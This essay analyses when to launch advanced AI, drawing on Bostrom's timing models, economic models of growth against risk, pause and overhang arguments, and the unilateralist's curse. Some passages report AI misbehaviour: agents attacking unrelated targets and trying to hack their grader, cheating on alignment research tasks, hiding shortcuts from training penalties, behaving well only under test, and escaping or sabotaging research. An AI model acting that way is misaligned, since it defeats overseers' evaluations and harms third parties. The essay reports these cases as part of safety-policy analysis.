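To choose a launch date, a developer needs to know how high the risk is and how quickly it is falling. Several models calculate the best date from these two numbers and the losses caused by waiting.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom extends his comparison of launching now with never launching by letting the risk of catastrophe fall over time. The hazard rates are still *m*₀ = 1/40 a year until launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fraction *g* each year as safety research advances. If *p*₀ is 50 per cent and *g* is 10 per cent, the risk is 45 per cent after one year and 40.5 per cent after two. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

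If the launch comes at time *t*, the average person can expect to live for another

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁

years. The first term is the expected number of years before launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

At the best date, waiting slightly longer would gain exactly as much as it lost. Let *P* be the risk at that date. Waiting reduces the risk at a rate of *rP* a year. Meanwhile people die at a rate of *m*₀, though only a share 1 − *P* of them would have survived an immediate launch. Those who live through the wait also gain a year for each year it lasts, which is 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would give them, or *m*₁. Gains and losses balance when

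*rP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*), or *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Setting *p*₀e^(−*rt*) equal to this and solving for *t* gives the best wait:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the answer is zero or negative, the developer should launch at once.

The starting risk *p*₀ doesn't appear in the formula for *P*. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, whether it started at 50 or 80 per cent. Starting at 80 per cent rather than 50 only lengthens the wait, by about four and a half years.

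| Yearly fall in risk (*g*) | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is better to accept a high risk. When progress is very fast, the risk soon falls to an acceptable level. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting becomes worthwhile once *g* is above about 2.3 per cent. The best wait peaks at about 9.6 years when *g* is near 8 per cent, and gets shorter as *g* rises further.

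### Too many early deaths

The model overstates deaths during a short wait by a factor of about three. Its hazard rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, or 200 million out of 8 billion, but the real number is about 62 million. Bostrom chose the rate because it gives the average person 40 more years of life, but it also gives people of every age the same chance of dying each year, when in fact most people die old.

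This matters most when safety improves slowly. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, a case for which the formula gives a wait of zero. Waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point and saves 40 million lives in expectation. About 62 million people die during that year, but an immediate launch would have saved only half of them in expectation, or 31 million. The first year of waiting is therefore worthwhile.

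If *g* is 10 per cent and the death rate stays at today's level, the best wait is about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk is 6 per cent instead of 19. The best wait for people now alive is somewhere between the two, because their death rate will rise as they age.

### The wait on the total view

Someone who holds the total view cares mainly about whether humanity reaches a long and good future. Let *b* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything other than the launch, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and suppose that a successful launch ends this risk. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

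e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

This is highest when *rP* = *b*(1 − *P*), so the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to *P* = *b*/(*b* + *r*). The formula is nearly the same as Bostrom's, with humanity's risk of extinction in place of each person's risk of death.

Nobody knows the true value of *b*, but assume for illustration that it is 0.1 per cent a year. If *p*₀ is 50 per cent and *g* is 10 per cent, the best wait is about 38 years, and the launch risk by then is 0.9 per cent. In Bostrom's model, about 61 per cent of the people now alive would die during that wait.

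Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best launch date is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the condition above, that the chance of a successful launch is growing by *b* a year.

Binder also saw a danger in the result. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war may care more about its own survival than humanity's. If it puts its yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent, its own interests would favour launching the AI after 17 years, when the risk from the AI is nearly 9 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the AI risk from 15 to 8 per cent could make things worse, because the government would launch immediately when it would otherwise have kept working.

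In a billion-year future, one percentage point of safety could justify a delay of up to 11 million years. That is the longest delay worth accepting for a fixed gain. The best wait here is only 38 years because each further year reduces the risk by less than the year before. After 38 years of steady progress, less than one percentage point of risk remains. Even if *b* were a hundred times lower, the best wait would be only about 81 years.

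### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

People may care less about years in the distant future, even their own. If each year counts about 3 per cent less than the one before, a year of life a century from now is worth a twentieth of a year today. Discounting at this rate removes most of the value of living to 1,400. It lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97 per cent to 44 per cent, and makes the best waits longer. The formula for *P* adds the discount rate to *m*₀ + *r* in the denominator.

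A better life after launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3 per cent discount rate, a starting risk of 50 per cent and *g* at 10 per cent, the best wait is 11.3 years if life stays as good as it is now and 6.7 years if it becomes twice as good. Even if life became infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, because a better life after launch also makes it more important to survive the launch.

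Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. His main version uses a typical estimate from health economics, under which doubling a life's discounted, quality-adjusted years makes that life only about 1.67 times as valuable.

The table shows the best wait when the starting risk is 50 per cent. The quality and risk-aversion rows also include the changes in the rows above them. The last row uses the assumed 0.1 per cent background risk.

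| Assumptions | *g* = 1% | *g* = 10% | *g* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Total view, no discounting | 170 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |

Even with risk aversion, the launch risk is 21 per cent when *g* is 10 per cent. Häggström doubts that people would accept such gambles. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about their own preferences, but Häggström rejects that reply as paternalism. The health-economics estimates come from questions about a person's own lifespan, so we can't infer from them how people feel about a gamble that includes their children and everyone else.

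People would also disagree about the date for selfish reasons. In the basic model, with *p*₀ at 50 per cent and *g* at 10 per cent, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch after about four months, and someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst-off should therefore set an earlier date. He rejects the contrary view that people have had a full life by about 70 and that the launch should therefore wait longer for the sake of the young. He thinks old age seems less worth extending mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure.

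### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, safety has improved at the same rate every year. Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice comes from a model in which safety progress is fastest just after AGI exists and then slows.

In his main scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to about 35 per cent after 0.3 years, 26 per cent after 1.3 years and, at the 5 per cent rate, 20 per cent after 6.3 years. The best choice in that case is to launch after 1.3 years. The best pause is 0.3 years if the risk starts at 5 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent or more. These results take into account discounting,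 a better life after launch and risk aversion.

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's tables because he assumed progress would slow down at those points. If the 25 per cent rate lasted three years instead of one, the best pause starting from a 50 per cent risk would be about 3.3 years. The model therefore supports pausing while safety work is going unusually well, but it can't be used to predict how long that will last.

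The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate from other causes during it. If ordinary death rates doubled once AGI existed, perhaps because near-AGI systems had made war or biological attacks more likely, the best pause would usually be shorter. If medicine cut death rates during the pause to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause with an initial 50 per cent risk of catastrophe would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

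The case for hurrying towards AGI is weaker than the case for pausing once it exists. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk of catastrophe is now 50 per cent, and safety research lowers it by 5 per cent a year. To test whether speed is desirable, Bostrom compares this schedule with getting AGI immediately, though nobody can do that. In both cases, the best pause after AGI is 1.3 years. Getting AGI immediately would bring the launch forward from 6.3 years away to 1.3, but would raise the risk at launch from 20 to 26 per cent.

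Hurrying is better with the model's death rate. With today's death rate, about 76 per cent of people now alive would survive both the wait and the launch on the normal schedule, compared with 73 per cent if developers hurried. The normal schedule is therefore better if only the number of survivors matters, though someone could still prefer to hurry because they discount the future or expect life after launch to be much better.

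### Launching when the tests are good enough

Developers won't know the true risk when AGI arrives, so Bostrom also models a developer who learns about it from tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time safety work has cut it by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

The average risk is 50 per cent at the start and 40 per cent by the first test. The developer's estimate then falls to 24 per cent if the system passes or rises to 64 per cent if it fails. More tests make the estimate more precise, and the developer launches when further waiting no longer seems worthwhile.

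The best plan is then a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date. In a scenario where AGI already exists and later progress is slow, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's true starting risk was 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it was 99 per cent. On average across the seven possible starting risks, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the launch risk from 23 to 21 per cent. If safety work goes faster in the later years, testing instead shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the launch risk.

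These gains are modest because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. But the model also optimistically assumes that a dangerous system fails tests as often as it would cause a catastrophe. A system that recognised tests and behaved well during them would pass however dangerous it was, and this false reassurance would lead the developer to launch sooner.

### How much risk wealth is worth

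Economists have studied the related question of how much risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In the first model in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones chose both numbers for illustration.

In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, or about six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk from AI is 1 per cent, another year of it brings an expected loss equal to 6 per cent of a year's consumption and raises consumption by 10 per cent. It is worth continuing until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent from the start, which is more than the gain, so people should never start using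 AI.

How long to use AI before stopping depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called curvature, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they are. It is then best to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. When *γ* is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and in Jones's model even infinite wealth would make the average American only about 17 per cent better off than today. It is then best to stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

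In Jones's second model, AI can also reduce deaths. People either adopt AI permanently, taking a single risk at the start, or never adopt it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
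| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone who already lives comfortably, more wealth can't justify much risk of death, but a longer life can. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With Jones's discount rate of 1 per cent, this alone justifies a risk of 25 per cent. Bostrom's method gives the same answer with Jones's death rates and discount rate, so most of the gap between Jones's 25 per cent and Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from their different assumptions about medicine and discounting.

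If people discount the future much less, the acceptable risk with infinite wealth and a halved death rate rises from 30 to 91 per cent when *γ* is 2. The figure is so high because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so every later generation loses the longer lives if people refuse. He also keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower death rates make the population grow faster permanently. The result is compatible with the case for caution on the total view, because later generations would lose very little from a 20-year delay if they got the longer lives either way. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk.

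Tom Houlden's 'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk' (2024) extends Jones's first model to include pauses and 2 per cent growth without AI. That growth gives people less reason to gamble on AI, and in one case shortens the best period of AI use from 37 to 15 years. Houlden then considers a six-month pause that reduces AI's yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. It raises the discounted value of the future by 3.3 per cent in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4 per cent in some others.

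Houlden's original results also suggested that even a pause of the best possible length was often not worth taking. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had sometimes made it return a good answer instead of the best one. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in more cases, so the original table isn't reliable evidence against pausing.

Spending on safety research could also make a wait more productive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases it considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is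 9.4 years and the risk at launch is 19 per cent. If spending raised the yearly fall to 50 per cent, the best wait would be 3.9 years and the risk at launch 3.4 per cent. Nobody who cares about both speed and safety should object to such an improvement, though it is unclear how far money can speed up the research.

### When existing models are already dangerous

In advising a late pause, Bostrom assumes that AGI is fairly safe until its developer launches it. The economist Li Gan (2026) drops this assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. He includes a state risk from the current AI and a transition risk from each step to a stronger one. In the scenario, which Gan takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe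 at full speed is 75 per cent.

A month's pause is worthwhile when

*m* × *A* > *w*.

Here *m* is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model for another month. Both *A* and *w* are cumulative hazards. At the start, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.386 (equivalent to the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe) and *w* is only 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little danger lies ahead, that pausing with the usual level of safety research makes things worse.

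A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Starting later is better only if early safety research loses some of its value as models change. If half of that early knowledge becomes useless by the end, and research on the strongest models is three times as productive as research on the first, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

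The size of these reductions depends partly on an assumption about the productivity of safety research. Gan set it so that a year's pause with an ordinary amount of research would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, as the AI Futures Project judged it would. He says nobody knows the true value. If it were below 57 per cent of the assumed value, no policy could both finish within a year of the original schedule and keep the danger under the monthly limit he considers.

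Whether to pause early or late depends less on that number. Bostrom may be right that researchers learn fastest from the finished system, but his plan also requires that they can study it safely. If a model can escape or sabotage the research during testing, the developer should stop earlier, with a weaker model. Several shorter pauses might also be better than one long one, though neither paper tests this directly.

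### Results that survive other inputs

The models' results are most similar when the risk is substantial and safety improves quickly. If the risk starts at 20 per cent or more and falls by 50 to 90 per cent a year, the best wait is about one to five years in all of Bostrom's constant-progress versions. On the total view, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent, it is about three to nine years. People with very different values could therefore agree on waiting for at least the first year.

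The estimates agree much less when progress is slow. At 1 per cent a year, the best wait starting from a 50 per cent risk ranges from nothing to 170 years, depending on how people discount the future and whether they count later generations. The advice to launch at once in this case is especially weak, because it no longer follows if today's actual death rate is used.

If the risk is already as low as 1 per cent, Bostrom's constant-progress versions favour launching at once unless safety is improving extraordinarily fast. The total view still favours a wait, but only of seven months if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Extremely long waits require progress to stay slow for decades, as well as either heavy discounting or great concern for later generations. They also have to be feasible, and in the main example in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two rival countries can sustain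 a joint pause for only about 19 months.

A developer who fixes the launch date in advance can also make a serious mistake by misjudging how fast the risk will fall. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and the developer expects it to halve every year, Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of 3.9 years and a risk of 3.4 per cent at launch. If the risk actually falls by only 10 per cent a year, it will still be 33 per cent on the planned date, and the developer should wait another five and a half years.

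## Whether waiting makes a mistake less likely

Waiting makes a launch safer only if people use the time to reduce the risk, and the rate at which they do so is an assumption in the timing models. If the real rate is close to zero, a developer who waits a year will launch a system that is almost as dangerous as it would have been without the delay.

### What people could do with the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would put more resources into operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, might expose a model that behaves well only when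 it recognises a test. Operational work is probably the easiest of these. Anthropic's models reached the real internet through a misconfigured test, and checking a test's configuration doesn't require a theory of alignment.

A delay also gives people time to notice mistakes they have already made. One of the intrusions by Anthropic's models happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. A six-week delay starting in January would have ended months before the company found the intrusion, while a year's delay would have left several months to investigate.

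Oversight institutions also take time to build. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every leading company, with the same access as employees, to check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. It would take months to recruit such a team and for the team to learn how the company works.

How much a pause reduces later danger depends heavily on how the laboratory uses the computers it frees. In one option that Gan studies, the laboratory uses all of them to serve customers. On Gan's assumptions, a month of that pause would lower all later danger by about 4 per cent, because researchers learn something even without dedicated computers. If the laboratory moved its capability computers to safety research instead, the month would lower later danger by about 17 per cent. Both figures rest on guesses about how productive the research is, but on almost any guess, a pause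 without safety research would achieve too little to justify the delay.

### Learning from weaker models

The main doubt about waiting is that useful safety work may require the dangerous system, or something close to it. Legg made this point in 2008, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose developed it in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they build it, see what it does wrong and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have restricted researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align those models pretty well, so there would have been little left to correct.

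Belrose also called the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 the last "pause". Researchers had no general system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. The best-known group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and Belrose wrote that it had since admitted its efforts had failed.

This history is decent evidence that theory alone achieves little, but we can't infer much from it about a pause today. The field was tiny before 2020, and its members had almost nothing to experiment on. During a pause now, researchers could experiment on models that can work for hours, deceive people and break into computers.

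Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023. He wrote that slowing down then to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models. This view suits his interests, since his company kept building throughout, but the errors of 2026 support it. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. GPT-4 could not have done this, so nobody could have learned how to prevent it by studying GPT-4.

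The same errors count against Belrose's optimism. She could hardly imagine GPT-4 being much more aligned, and thought it almost impossible for a model to trick its training, since training acts directly on the numbers inside it. Training also acted directly on the model in Google's accidental run, but the penalty covered the wrong thing, and the model apparently learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. If alignment is harder than Belrose thought, feedback from strong models is more useful to researchers, and they have more work to do during a pause that begins once those models exist.

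### AI as a safety researcher

Newer models can also do some of the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a small version of the problem of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisor. A weak model trains a stronger one, and the score runs from 0 per cent, if the strong model only matches the weak one, to 100 per cent, if it reaches its best possible performance. Two human researchers scored 23 per cent in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 97 per cent after five more days, for about $18,000.

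Their best method scored 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on programming, neither of which they had used to develop it. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Some copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one give that answer.

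Anthropic's later study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reported more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. In separate work on deception in a small model, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20 per cent. That comparison favours Claude because the humans could not test and revise their methods. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

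A month of safety work is therefore probably worth much more now than it was in 2023. But both studies used problems with a numerical score, and Anthropic warns that most alignment problems are harder to score. It expects the bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. If AI can try a thousand methods in a week, but people need six months to work out whether the tests measure the right thing, faster research doesn't remove the need to wait. Capability research may also gain more from AI help than safety research, because improvements in capability are usually easier to detect than improvements in trustworthiness.

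All this favours pausing when models are capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour but too weak to do lasting damage. That period may be short. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

### Overhang

If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers can advance unusually fast when it ends. People call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on advancing AI capabilities. If the ban ended suddenly, developers could immediately train systems with far more computing power than anyone had used before, and the systems' abilities might jump.

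Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times as great after ten years. She considered this a serious danger because she thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from abrupt progress. Developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones when progress is gradual, but not after a jump.

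In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that doesn't pause takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms top experts, and its computing power doubles every six months. If the laboratory pauses for the first year, it restarts with four times the computing power, which doubles the speed of its research. It then needs about 11 months, so it finishes about five months late instead of twelve. The second half of the gain in capability, which carries three quarters of the danger, takes about two months instead of three.

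An early pause followed by a sprint therefore gives researchers twelve extra months with the weakest models and takes away nearly seven with stronger ones. If Belrose and Amodei are right about which models teach researchers most, that could be a bad trade. Gan's model may understate the harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that in models of this kind, the risk from advancing depends on how far capability moves, not how fast, so a jump counts as no more dangerous than a gradual rise of the same size.

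AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several questions on which the argument depends. One is whether a laboratory that resumes larger training runs catches up to where it would have been without the restriction or continues at its old rate. AI Impacts expects it to catch up partway. Another is whether the restriction ends suddenly or gradually.

It also matters how many chips companies buy during the pause. Belrose's rate of improvement would give a developer about a third more computing power per dollar after a year. Gan's fourfold increase also requires companies to keep buying chips at a very high rate. In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one side argued that demand from the leading laboratories drives progress in the inputs to AI, so a pause would slow that progress too. A critic answered that video games had created the market for these chips, and that people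 would want more of them to run existing models. The critic is probably right that purchases would continue, but investors would presumably spend less if they could no longer expect a stronger model next year.

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example. This is mild evidence against a jump, though few technologies have depended on an input that improves as fast as computer chips.

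As part of a pause, governments could also limit chip production, or restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. Belrose thought hardware restrictions would be much harder politically because chips have many other uses. A simpler remedy is to limit the speed of development after the pause. Gan shows that a laboratory starting a year late can follow the original schedule exactly while using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. It can use the rest for safety, so the extra chips become an advantage. Belrose doubted that governments would end a pause this carefully and expected them to lift it quickly or haphazardly.

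*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* raises the further problem that cheaper hardware lets more groups build superintelligence, including some that can't afford a safety team. A speed limit on the leaders would not solve this problem, which grows with the length of the pause. Even at Gan's rate of growth, a laboratory's computing power rises by only about 17 per cent in six weeks. The overhang argument is therefore strong against a ten-year ban on training that doesn't restrict chips and ends suddenly, but weak against a short postponement or a steady slowdown.

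### Ten years of other risks

While people wait for a safer superintelligence, they remain exposed to dangers it might have removed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares these dangers with the risk from superintelligence itself, taking most of its figures from Ord's *The Precipice*. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war and the same for climate change. With other environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters, the total comes to roughly 0.003 per cent a year. The paper's guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay spent on alignment research removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

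The comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, which the paper treats as a transition risk because they depend on a new technology. Ord put their risk at 1 in 30 for this century. Together with other risks from human activity, many of them unforeseen, they bring the total to about 8 per cent. The classification is doubtful because, once thousands of people can make a lethal pathogen, one of them might do so in any year.

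Suppose, then, that all these risks accumulate evenly. Over ten years they come to about 0.9 per cent, and alignment research lowers the risk from AI from 50 to 40 per cent. Launching at once gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival. Waiting gives

(1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.40) = 59.5 per cent.

The other risks would have to reach nearly 17 per cent over the decade, or about 1.8 per cent a year, to cancel the benefit of waiting. But if the risk from AI starts at 5 per cent and ten years of work lowers it only to 4.5, waiting slightly reduces the chance of survival, from 95 per cent with an immediate launch to 94.6. Someone who thinks AI is already fairly safe, or that alignment research is slow, could therefore reasonably oppose a ten-year delay on safety grounds alone.

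The estimate of one percentage point a year is the weakest part of this comparison, and it predates most research on current models. The background figures could be too low if existing AI helps more people make weapons during the delay. They could also overstate the risk of waiting, because they are based on the assumption that a successful superintelligence would end all these dangers at once.

The paper recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, rather than building AI first, which some people proposed in the nanotechnology debates.

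### Growing out of danger

If the background risk never fell below some fixed level, humanity would eventually die out. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that in that case people should launch a superintelligence at some point, however dangerous it is. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, describes a more hopeful possibility, in which the risk rises as technology advances and then falls as people grow rich. A poor society accepts dangerous technology because it badly needs the extra income, but as it grows richer it gains less from more income and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety.

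Faster growth in this model raises the yearly risk at first, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that people may still be safer overall because they face fewer years of risk. For example, a risk of 0.5 per cent a year for 40 years gives about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. If doubling the growth rate cut the dangerous period to 20 years, the same yearly risk would give a chance of about 10 per cent.

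Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put the argument more generally. Let *A* be the level of technology and δ(*A*) the yearly risk at that level. If technology advances at a speed *v*(*A*), the cumulative hazard is

*H* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−*H*). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and so halves *H*. If *H* is infinite because technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Stopping forever at a dangerous level is fatal too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

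This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that people should hurry AI, because the result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves only with time, so that the yearly risk after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. The chance of survival is about 14 per cent if technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, but extinction is certain if it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5. AI probably falls between this example and the case where everything speeds up together, since it can speed up some alignment research but can't do much to hurry a legislature or a ten-year study of how people use the technology.

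The argument also concerns state risk, whereas launching superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. In the simplest case, each dangerous invention is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, and doing it earlier does not change the risk. Advocates of delay deny that the chance is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, and thinks its risks depend heavily on developers' choices.

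Wealth may not make people careful either. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that getting richer doesn't remove this fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if an AI's values became fixed before anyone recognised a growing danger, the AI might underestimate the danger and fail to act. Both problems would leave the yearly risk high even after society could afford to reduce it.

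### Measuring progress in safety

Developers can't directly observe how much danger a month of research removes. The best available substitute may be to check whether corrections keep working as models improve. The method from Anthropic's April study failed on a commercial model, while the methods from its later study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those Claude developed them on. If corrections kept working over several generations, early safety work would be worth more than Belrose thought, but if researchers had to start again with each model, most of the work would have to wait until late.

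Unexpected faults are also evidence of whether safety is keeping up with capability. Before training a model, a developer could publish the faults it expects and their likely frequency, and outside testers could compare the forecast with what they find. One team could hide a flaw in a model for another team to look for. Safety would be improving faster than capability if forecasts became more accurate and searches more successful as models grew stronger. It would be falling behind if serious faults kept turning up months later, or if users found them first.

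A fall in visible misbehaviour is much weaker evidence, as Google's accidental run showed. High scores on familiar tests have a similar weakness, so Anthropic also used tests that Claude had not seen during the research in its later study. It did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks.

Capability and safety research can also speed up by different amounts. If capability improved 1.9 times as fast as before, the rate METR measured at Anthropic, but safety research went only 1.3 times as fast, developers would complete about a third less safety research for each advance in capability, even though both had sped up.

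In its review, METR judged the risk from a model to be low mainly because of the model's limits. If evaluators could one day judge the risk from a far more capable model to be low because they had good evidence of its alignment, that would be clear progress in safety.

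## Whether a delay would hold among competing developers

A developer that uses a delay well makes only its own system safer. If a rival launches in the meantime, everyone faces the rival's mistakes instead. Each additional developer raises the chance that one will launch too soon.

### The most optimistic developer

Suppose ten developers could each launch a system that is unsafe. All of them test it carefully, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one launches. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, each developer would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5 per cent.

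Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and they all mean well but judge the step differently. The most optimistic of them then decides for everyone, and that person is more likely than the others to have made a mistake. Something similar happens when oil companies bid for a field of unknown size, because the winner is often the company that overestimated it most.

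One remedy is for developers to treat each other's restraint as evidence. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each developer judges such systems correctly 95 per cent of the time. A developer that judges the system safe and knows nothing else can be 95 per cent confident that it is. That confidence should fall to 50 per cent if one equally good judge has independently refused to launch, and to 5 per cent if two have. The three philosophers proposed that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests, and might instead follow a majority vote.

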